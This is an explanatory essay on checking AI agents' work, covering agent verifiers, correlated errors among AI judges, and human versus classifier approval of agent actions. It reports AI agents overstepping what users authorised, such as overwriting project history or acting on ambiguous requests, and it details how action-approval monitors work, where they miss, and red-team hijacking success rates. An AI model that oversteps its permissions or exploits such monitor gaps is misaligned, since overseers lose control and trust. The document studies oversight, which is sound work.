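A reviewer can run the code in a patch, but a computer-use agent often leaves nothing to run. It works through websites by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a Microsoft Research system that uses the record of such a session to judge whether the agent did what the user wanted. Its design follows four principles.

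- **Specific criteria that don't overlap.** A model writes a scoring sheet from the task alone, before anyone shows it what the agent did. When one call did both jobs, it tended to write criteria that fitted the agent's behavior. Models also invent requirements. Asked to grade a search for a concert and songs by its performers, an earlier version took off points for missing ticket prices that the user had never mentioned.
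- **Separate scores for process and outcome.** An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it can't pass gets full marks for process, although the task has failed.
- **Blame only for what the agent controls.** An item being out of stock doesn't lower the process score, and an early mistake counts once. An agent that wrongly picked Timberlake as the longest surname in two boy bands lost points for that, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth.
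- **Evidence from every screenshot.** The system rates each screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones closely. A typical session with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls.

Rosset and colleagues compared the system with two older verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on 140 sessions labeled by Microsoft's experts and 106 labeled by outside annotators. They also ran the older verifiers with GPT-5.2, the model the new system uses. The table gives false acceptances as a share of failed sessions and false alarms as a share of successful ones.

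| Verifier and model | False acceptances, Microsoft labels | False acceptances, outside labels | False alarms, Microsoft labels | False alarms, outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

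A newer model can account for part of the drop in false acceptances, although Rosset and colleagues credit the design instead. On Microsoft's sessions, upgrading the model alone cut WebVoyager's false acceptance rate from 45% to 10%, most of the way to the Universal Verifier's 1%. But WebVoyager improved largely by becoming stricter, so it also rejected many more successful sessions. The Universal Verifier accepted fewer failures on Microsoft's sessions without rejecting so many more successes. On the outside sessions, however, it rejected more successes than either upgraded rival.

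A verifier that rejects nearly a third of good work but passes very little bad work is a good filter for training data, where losing some successful sessions does little harm. It would be expensive for an office that has a person recheck every rejection.

### Who checks the checker?

A third model could check the reviewer, but it would need checking too. The usual solution is to have people label a sample of the work and compare the checker's verdicts with theirs. A sample is enough to estimate how often the checker is wrong. The estimate depends on the quality of the sampling and the labels, and the Universal Verifier shows how both can mislead.

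Rosset and colleagues report that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but they measure its agreement using labels that annotators settled on after seeing its verdict and reasons. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the verifier and the outside annotators was 0.58 with those labels and 0.39 with the annotators' first labels, which they gave without seeing the verdict. Between pairs of annotators, it was 0.53 to 0.57. The verifier rejected 62% of the sessions that people at first called successful.

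After seeing the verifier's verdicts, the annotators changed 34 of their own, 31 of them from success to failure in agreement with the verifier. Some changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had marked as successful a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions, then noticed a cheaper one in the results. In other cases, the annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. Someone who hadn't seen the verifier's verdicts could have reviewed the 34 cases to find out which changes were corrections.

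Human labels can be wrong even when nothing influences them. An expert on the Microsoft team rechecked 30 sessions that annotators for another benchmark had marked as successful, and judged eight to be failures. In one, the agent had to pick the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but it picked an item with a mobile screenshot.

The 1% false-acceptance rate also needs caution because the designers measured it on the same 140 sessions they used to track their progress as they revised the verifier, so they may have fitted it to those sessions. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, which tests a mechanical verifier that compares the outputs of scientific programs. After they stopped changing the verifier, they created new test cases and had people judge 200 of them without seeing its verdicts.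 The verifier passed 2 of 100 wrong outputs and rejected 2 of 100 right ones. With only 100 outputs of each kind, each true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

Sampling the verdicts that people will rely on is also important. For *CUA-Universe* (2026), three annotators rescored 480 computer-use sessions that an AI judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected, again without seeing its scores. They found that 475 of the accepted sessions were fully successful and the other five partly successful, while 25 of the rejected sessions were fully successful. Because the judge doesn't normally accept and reject equal numbers of sessions, the researchers weighted the results by its actual acceptance rate, which gave an overall agreement of 97%.

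Human labels are expensive, and AI judges can reduce the number needed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two models from different companies labeled 150 sessions. People then reviewed all 74 sessions on which the models disagreed and a random 30 of the 76 on which they agreed. Reviewing only the disagreements would have missed any session that both models got wrong in the same way.

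Showing that a checker rarely accepts wrong work takes a large sample. If people examine 300 randomly chosen acceptances and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of accepted work is wrong. One run of the checker may not be enough either. With identical instructions, the Universal Verifier's kappa on Microsoft's sessions ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across runs. The result also applies only to the agent whose work people labeled. All 246 sessions in the Microsoft study came from Fara-7B, a small agent, and a stronger one might make mistakes that are fewer but harder to see. An operator who changes the agent therefore needs new labels, even if the checker stays the same.

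## How independent is one AI model from another as a checker?

A company that doesn't fully trust one AI reviewer can add a second, but the second helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. If their errors are correlated, meaning that both reviewers make mistakes on the same items more often than they would by chance, the second check can be much less useful than it seems.

### What a second check is worth

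Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of wrong work, and that an item passes only if both accept it. If their misses are unrelated, the second checker also misses 10% of what got past the first, so 1% of wrong work gets past both. More generally, the share that both miss is

p² + φp(1 − p)

where p is the share that each checker misses and φ (phi) is the correlation between their misses. φ is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they always fall on the same items.

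| Correlation (φ) | Wrong items that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.39 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.39, the second checker misses 45 of the 100 wrong items that got past the first, although it misses only 10% of wrong work overall. Correlation does reduce false alarms, however. If each checker also rejects 10% of correct work, two checkers with uncorrelated false alarms together reject 19% of it, compared with about 15% at a correlation of 0.39.

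Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a version for checkers that miss different shares, p₁ and p₂:

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A less similar checker isn't necessarily a better one. If the second checker misses 20% of wrong work instead of 10%, but the correlation is 0.2 instead of 0.39, 44 items in 1,000 get past both, almost as many as before.

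### Nine judges, two votes

The figure of 0.39 comes from an experiment in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Each model got between 28% and 36% of the pairs wrong, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

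Kohli converted this into an effective number of votes, which is how many unrelated judges would carry as much information as the panel. For k judges, the formula is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. In a simulation of nine unrelated judges with the same individual weaknesses, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, although chance alone would produce fewer than one such item. They all gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Disagreement was still a useful warning, since the majority was right on only 63% of the items that split the panel.

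Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli also found about two effective votes when the same models did a different task, choosing the better of two replies.

In the sentence task, an "error" is a disagreement with most people about what a sentence implies, so models that make the same error might share a defensible reading. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes. Errors might correlate differently in code review, which requires another kind of judgment.

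### Companies whose models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. In another set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than random guessers.

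After adjusting for other characteristics, models from the same company shared more of their errors than models from different companies, by 2 percentage points in the smaller set and 7 in the larger. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies. They make fewer errors, but a second model may catch a smaller share of them.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This judge overrated less accurate models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was greater for models from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Shared mistakes can therefore look like favoritism toward a company's own models.

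A checker with a different design may still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, ordinary language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were unrelated. Using Jev for the cases where it was confident and an inexpensive language model for the rest improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Part of the overlap may come from a shared convention of scoring strictly, because Jev and the language models all gave lower scores than people did on most of the rating tasks.

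### Does a different vendor help?

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favorable evidence for using another vendor's model as a checker. It tested 37 models on nine kinds of problem, from Sudoku to science questions, and measured how much the share of right answers rose when only the answers a checker accepted were counted. Strong reasoning models improved the results least when they checked their own answers, more when they checked a model from the same family, and most when they checked one from another family. The more a checker's solutions resembled the solver's, the more often it accepted wrong answers.

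Some of this advantage may arise because the other families included weaker models, whose answers left more room for improvement than a strong model's own answers, which are mostly right. This would explain the gains better than it would explain why checkers similar to the model being checked accepted more wrong answers.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 150 errors planted in work by Claude Opus 4.6. One Claude review and one review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. But the mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer than Claude, not because it is a different model. On the 29 pieces of work that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance.

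The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Claude missed 94, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses was roughly 0.31. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, found fewer errors on its own than a fresh Claude session did.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) found no benefit from switching model families. Models received 300 claims, each with a fixed packet of evidence, and classified the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it, conflicting or insufficient. The study measured the overlap in errors on a scale where 0 is what the models' accuracy alone would predict and 1 means that all their errors fall on the same claims. Two Qwen models of different sizes scored 0.52, while the larger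 Qwen model and Google's Gemma, which is of similar size, scored 0.78. This second pair both got 124 claims wrong and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure in which models propose quotations for and against a claim and an auditor judges what each quotation shows, without knowing which side proposed it. They expected a Gemma auditor to repeat fewer of the larger Qwen model's mistakes than a Qwen auditor would. On claims the Qwen model had got wrong by itself, the procedure was wrong in 32 of 59 verdicts with the Gemma auditor and 24 of 52 with the Qwen auditor. Contrary to their expectation, it was wrong more often with the Gemma auditor, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

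The two larger models seem to have made the same errors because both tended to call the evidence insufficient. For example, one claim named two men who were jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the prison sentences but did not name the men. The small Qwen model accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while the larger Qwen model and Gemma called the evidence insufficient. Their instructions asked for evidence of the whole claim, so some of these shared "errors" may come from reading the instructions strictly.

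The largest improvement came from pairing this reluctant Qwen model with the small one as auditor, which raised its score by 10 percentage points, to 186 correct claims out of 300. The small model got the same number right on its own.

Gorbett and colleagues explain why lower correlation may help so little. They had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true, and also read the models' verdicts with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share also depends on each model's accuracy, and it ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs.

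A different vendor's model is still a sensible first candidate when the alternative is the model that did the work. A company can choose better by testing candidates on a sample of known errors from its own agents and counting how many each one catches that the current checker misses.

### Do products go easy on their own code?

People also recommend a different vendor because they suspect that a company's reviewer will be lenient with code from the same company. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, collected 248,641 pull requests that one AI product had written and at least one AI product had reviewed. In 84% of them, the product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it. Four products reviewed enough of both their own and other products' pull requests for a comparison.

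| Reviewer | Comments per pull request, other products' code | Comments per pull request, its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |

Three of these four reviewers commented 58% to 65% more on their own product's code, whereas a lenient reviewer would probably comment less. Most of the difference came from a minority of pull requests with very many comments, and the overall distributions were similar. The two groups of pull requests may also have differed in size, language and project.

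The study therefore found no sign of leniency, but it can't rule leniency out, because nobody checked whether the comments were right or what the reviewers had missed. It also compared products rather than models, and a product can run several models or the same model as a rival product.

Researchers can test for favoritism by removing a vendor's judges and seeing whether the results change. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) used models from three vendors to label how sixty language models behave when a user pushes them. It then repeated its analysis, leaving out one vendor's judges at a time, and the main differences between vendors remained statistically significant in every case.

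Hiding which model wrote an answer guards against deliberate favoritism but not against shared mistakes. The models in *Verification Mirage* were more lenient toward their own wrong answers even though they weren't told who had written them.

### What makes a check more independent

Asking the same model again adds little. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches for Django, a web framework. When they repeated 20 of Claude Opus 5.5's reviews, none of the verdicts changed. In a follow-up, three models each reviewed patches at three levels of effort, and two wrong patches passed all nine of their reviews.

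These reviewers could run tests, but every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the 55 wrong patches in the main sample. That rate may overstate their errors, because for 32 of those patches the bug report may not have required what the failing test checked. Memory may also have made the reviews less independent. In 107 of Opus's 270 reviews, remembering the project's official fix seemed to influence its verdict. Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches in those reviews and 46% in the others, although the patches in the first group may also have been harder to judge.

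It is worth checking what a reviewer ran, because a reviewer that can run code may not run the program it is judging. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent with permission to run code accepted none of 157 faulty programs but rejected 18% of 143 correct ones. Running the programs probably doesn't explain this result, since the agent's logs show that it ran a program it was supposed to judge only once. It used commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that.

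A reviewer's check is more independent when the reviewer runs the submitted code, as the critic did with the COBOL rewrite, and the result can overturn its opinion. A mechanical check is even more independent, but only for the faults it covers.

In the fact-checking study, for example, a program checked that every quotation appeared in the evidence. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the researchers deliberately supplied only evidence about other claims, including a mention of a prank website called React 365. The small Qwen model quoted this mention as a refutation. The program passed the quotation because it was genuine, and another copy of the model, acting as auditor, accepted the refutation. The larger Qwen auditor rejected it, but a source about the actual claim would have been a better safeguard than another model checking the same evidence.

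Asking two models about both a claim and its opposite can expose errors they share, even when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked the two questions separately, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, both must have accepted a false one. In the models' written answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes, this test revealed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both had accepted. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. An operator could likewise ask whether a patch handles an empty file and, in a separate conversation, whether it fails on one.

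The second checker also shouldn't see the first one's verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which models that were shown a score shifted their own scores toward it, even when told to ignore it.

A person can bring knowledge that models lack, such as what the customer meant. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. That comparison is biased toward people, because the majority of the same group of people defined the right answers and the calculation drew each person's label at random.

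Human reviewers are less independent when they rely on the same AI summary. If a summary of a failed session leaves out the failure, five people who read only the summary will probably all miss it. Pavlíček and colleagues also cite an experiment in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong AI explanation did worse than readers who saw no explanation. Passages from the sources were a safer aid. A company can keep its reviewers more independent by showing them the work and the test results first, and the AI's summary only after they have recorded a verdict.

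## Do people catch more of an agent's mistakes than automated checks do?

A person may have knowledge that no model or test contains, but it helps only if the person looks closely enough to notice the mistake. Long before there were AI agents to supervise, psychologists doubted that people would reliably look that closely.

### People as supervisors of machines

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person watches for trouble. Laboratory studies had found that even a highly motivated person can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. To keep operators alert, some plants made them write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect trouble instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

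Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". The operator also loses the skills and the detailed picture of the process that come from running it. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer has had no such preparation.

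Later researchers used the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to favor a machine's suggestion over other evidence. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine hasn't reported. In one experiment, every pilot who received a false instruction to shut down an engine did so, though in interviews the same pilots said they would only have reduced the engine to idle. Researchers also describe an out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who only monitor a system lose track of what it is doing and perform poorly when they have to step in.

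A user approving an agent's commands has to answer each request, unlike an operator watching a dial. But if almost every command is harmless, the user can click "approve" with as little thought as an operator copying down numbers.

### How a model approves an agent's actions

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a model that answers these requests in the user's place. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this feature is called auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward.

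Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because the user can inspect those changes later. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, go to a classifier, which is a separate call to a model. Users can still forbid particular actions or require their own approval for them, and those rules apply before the classifier does, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*.

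The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the classifier doesn't read files or web pages that might contain an attacker's instructions. But without the earlier results, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

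More than 20 default rules define what the classifier should block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the organization, weakening security or bypassing reviews on shared systems. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else.

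The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning toward blocking, and then reasons at length about anything it flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

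*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent for Codex. Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. It needs approval to do anything outside the sandbox. With Auto-review, a second agent decides each request by considering what the user wants, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. It gives reasons when it refuses, and repeated refusals end the run.

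OpenAI gives an "illustrative" snapshot of how this works inside the company.

| What happened | Out of 10,000 actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved by Auto-review | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three. Auto-review was much more convenient, but the snapshot can't establish that it was safe because it doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. To measure safety, OpenAI used artificial cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 99.3% of actions in three categories of attack that use planted instructions. Across all categories of attack, the second figure fell to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues considered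 most of the additional misses too minor to block.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment that compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

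The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the classifier and the human tester, 943 commands (89.6%) would have been blocked, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone and 13.6% for the tester alone.

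The testers also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed. They blocked 15% of the commands it caught but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Perhaps some commands looked less dangerous to both people and models.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Bainbridge would have predicted this decline, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 or more prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Tiredness also can't explain most of the misses, because testers let through about five out of six dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts.

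Familiarity and personal risk might explain more, since the testers were working on unfamiliar code and had nothing to lose from a mistake. Developers who could lose a week of their own work would probably read the prompts more carefully, though we can't tell from the experiment how much more. The experiment also tested only one kind of decision. Someone who approves a dangerous command without reading it might still notice that a report has the wrong sales figures.

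The results cover only the planted commands, so they don't show how many harmless ones the testers or the classifier would have blocked. Anthropic was also testing its own product just as it was making it the default. In a commentary with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people get tired of confirming actions and that auto mode is the better option. But he points out that auto mode would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

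These limits seem unlikely to reverse the result for routine approval of commands, because the gap is so large. But they make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often a developer would stop a dangerous command in their own project.

### Actions in real projects

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent's actions did and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

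This comparison avoids the artificial setting but has other problems. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more minor incidents in auto mode, its share of serious ones would be lower even if serious harm was equally common in both modes. Finally, the grader was a model, with no reported human check of its grades.

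An earlier test suggests that attentive people can do much better than the paid testers. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and the classifier allowed 17% of them. Some were found because an employee had refused the action, and others because they were flagged afterward. So at least some employees were reading their prompts, though the test can't show how often they missed something.

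In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), which didn't amount to permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier has to infer what a user meant by such a request, which the user already knows. Anthropic concedes that for users who check every action carefully, moving to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

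The classifier does far worse when permission is unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. They examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorized ones, partly because more than a third of all the actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions that did reach it and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

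| Dangerous or unauthorized actions | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| Commands planted in the tester experiment | 11% |
| Real cases in which Claude went too far | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, only actions the classifier judged | 70% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions | 81% |

Anthropic has given the classifier more information about its surroundings since Ji and colleagues published in April, which may explain part of the difference. Ji and colleagues see no contradiction with Anthropic's figures, because they deliberately chose tasks unlike its normal traffic. The table shows that the 89% applies to plainly dangerous commands, but they didn't test people on the same tasks, so we can't conclude from it that a person would do better.

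Deliberate attacks, or red-teaming, also helped reduce misses. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared its successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier and cut its miss rate on Apollo's tests from 12% to 7%. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded when those models ran without auto mode, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against a GPT-5.6 model with Auto-review and 19.03% without it. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Neither test included human approvers, so neither shows how well a human reviewer would have done.

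### Plans and permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported when it introduced auto mode. Many people may approve by reflex, as Anthropic infers, but the rate alone is weak evidence of this because most of the commands are probably safe. OpenAI's Auto-review, which checks every request it receives, approves about 99% of them. The tester experiment is better evidence of inattention because the right answer was to refuse.

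Anthropic reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan describes, before work begins, what the agent intends to do, and users usually have an opinion about that. A permission prompt interrupts them with a single technical command, and refusing it delays the work. The form of the question therefore seems to affect how much thought people give it.

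A user who rejects a plan hasn't necessarily caught a mistake. They may want only one step changed, or may have thought of something better after reading the plan. Plans probably also need changes more often than commands need blocking. The 39% figure is good evidence that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how well they judge them.

Frequent permission prompts also lead people to turn off the checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. For these users, the alternative to an automated approver is often no approval step.

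### When people follow wrong advice

People have more time to review finished work than to approve a command. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, and recommends that people supervise agents during the work. The tester experiment weakens the case for such supervision, at least where it means answering permission prompts. However, studies of people judging AI answers are not encouraging about output review either.

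The best-known figure comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three main experiments in which people solved puzzles designed to suggest a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. They consulted it on only about half of the puzzles, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of all the puzzles where the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer.

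| First experiment | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group.

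Shaw and Nave's 80% shows how readily people adopt a fluent answer instead of working out their own. It doesn't measure how often a professional reviewer would pass an agent's faulty work, because these participants wanted help with a puzzle, nobody had asked them to review anything, and Shaw and Nave had chosen questions on which the wrong answer feels right.

### Checking what an agent did

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether a computer-use agent had answered questions correctly. They had about five minutes for each question and could use the web freely. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. The participants judged 72.9% of the answers correctly with the usual display of the agent's steps and screenshots, and 77.1% with a new display that listed the task's requirements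 and the agent's assumptions and linked them to the evidence.

The published averages imply that the new display didn't help people catch more errors. They accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and the whole improvement came from two fewer false alarms. The new display did help people find errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But it also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at an average of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Green check marks beside the requirements may have reassured them, even though the agent could be wrong about whether it had met a requirement.

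People often accepted wrong answers because the agent's method seemed reasonable. In an earlier study by the same researchers, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

Microsoft's Universal Verifier accepted 1% to 8% of failed sessions, while these people accepted 46% of wrong answers. But the verifier was checking a smaller agent on different tasks, so the two results can't show whether people or models are better at catching mistakes.

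### Bugs that pass the tests

People look more useful when the automated check is a test suite with gaps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, had an error that the automated checks caught in another third, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the rest. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

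Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The automated checks had caught none of the 71, because the researchers chose defects that would pass. The result shows that people can find errors that tests miss, but not that people are better than tests in general. Success rose with skill, from 16.7% of silent defects among beginners to 39.1% among intermediate programmers and 57.1% among advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

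Participants rarely knew when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The way they spent their time was a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect. They took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. On the tasks where they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, when they may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual inputs.

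A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the overall catch rate did not differ between silent defects that came before a visible failure and those that came after. Still, the result fits Bainbridge's advice that "automatic systems should fail obviously", since people can't count on noticing failures that aren't obvious.

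The strongest evidence for human judgment comes from experts. For example, maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and OpenAI engineers found faults in the tests themselves. Both groups did better than a test suite, but a good AI reviewer that can run the code and invent new tests would be harder to beat. The experts also had the time and the instructions to examine each item. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks, so it may not reflect how people oversee agents in their ordinary work. It is unclear whether a maintainer with dozens of pull requests waiting would review them as the maintainers in METR's study did, or more like the paid testers who clicked through prompts.

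## Can human review keep up with the amount of work agents produce?

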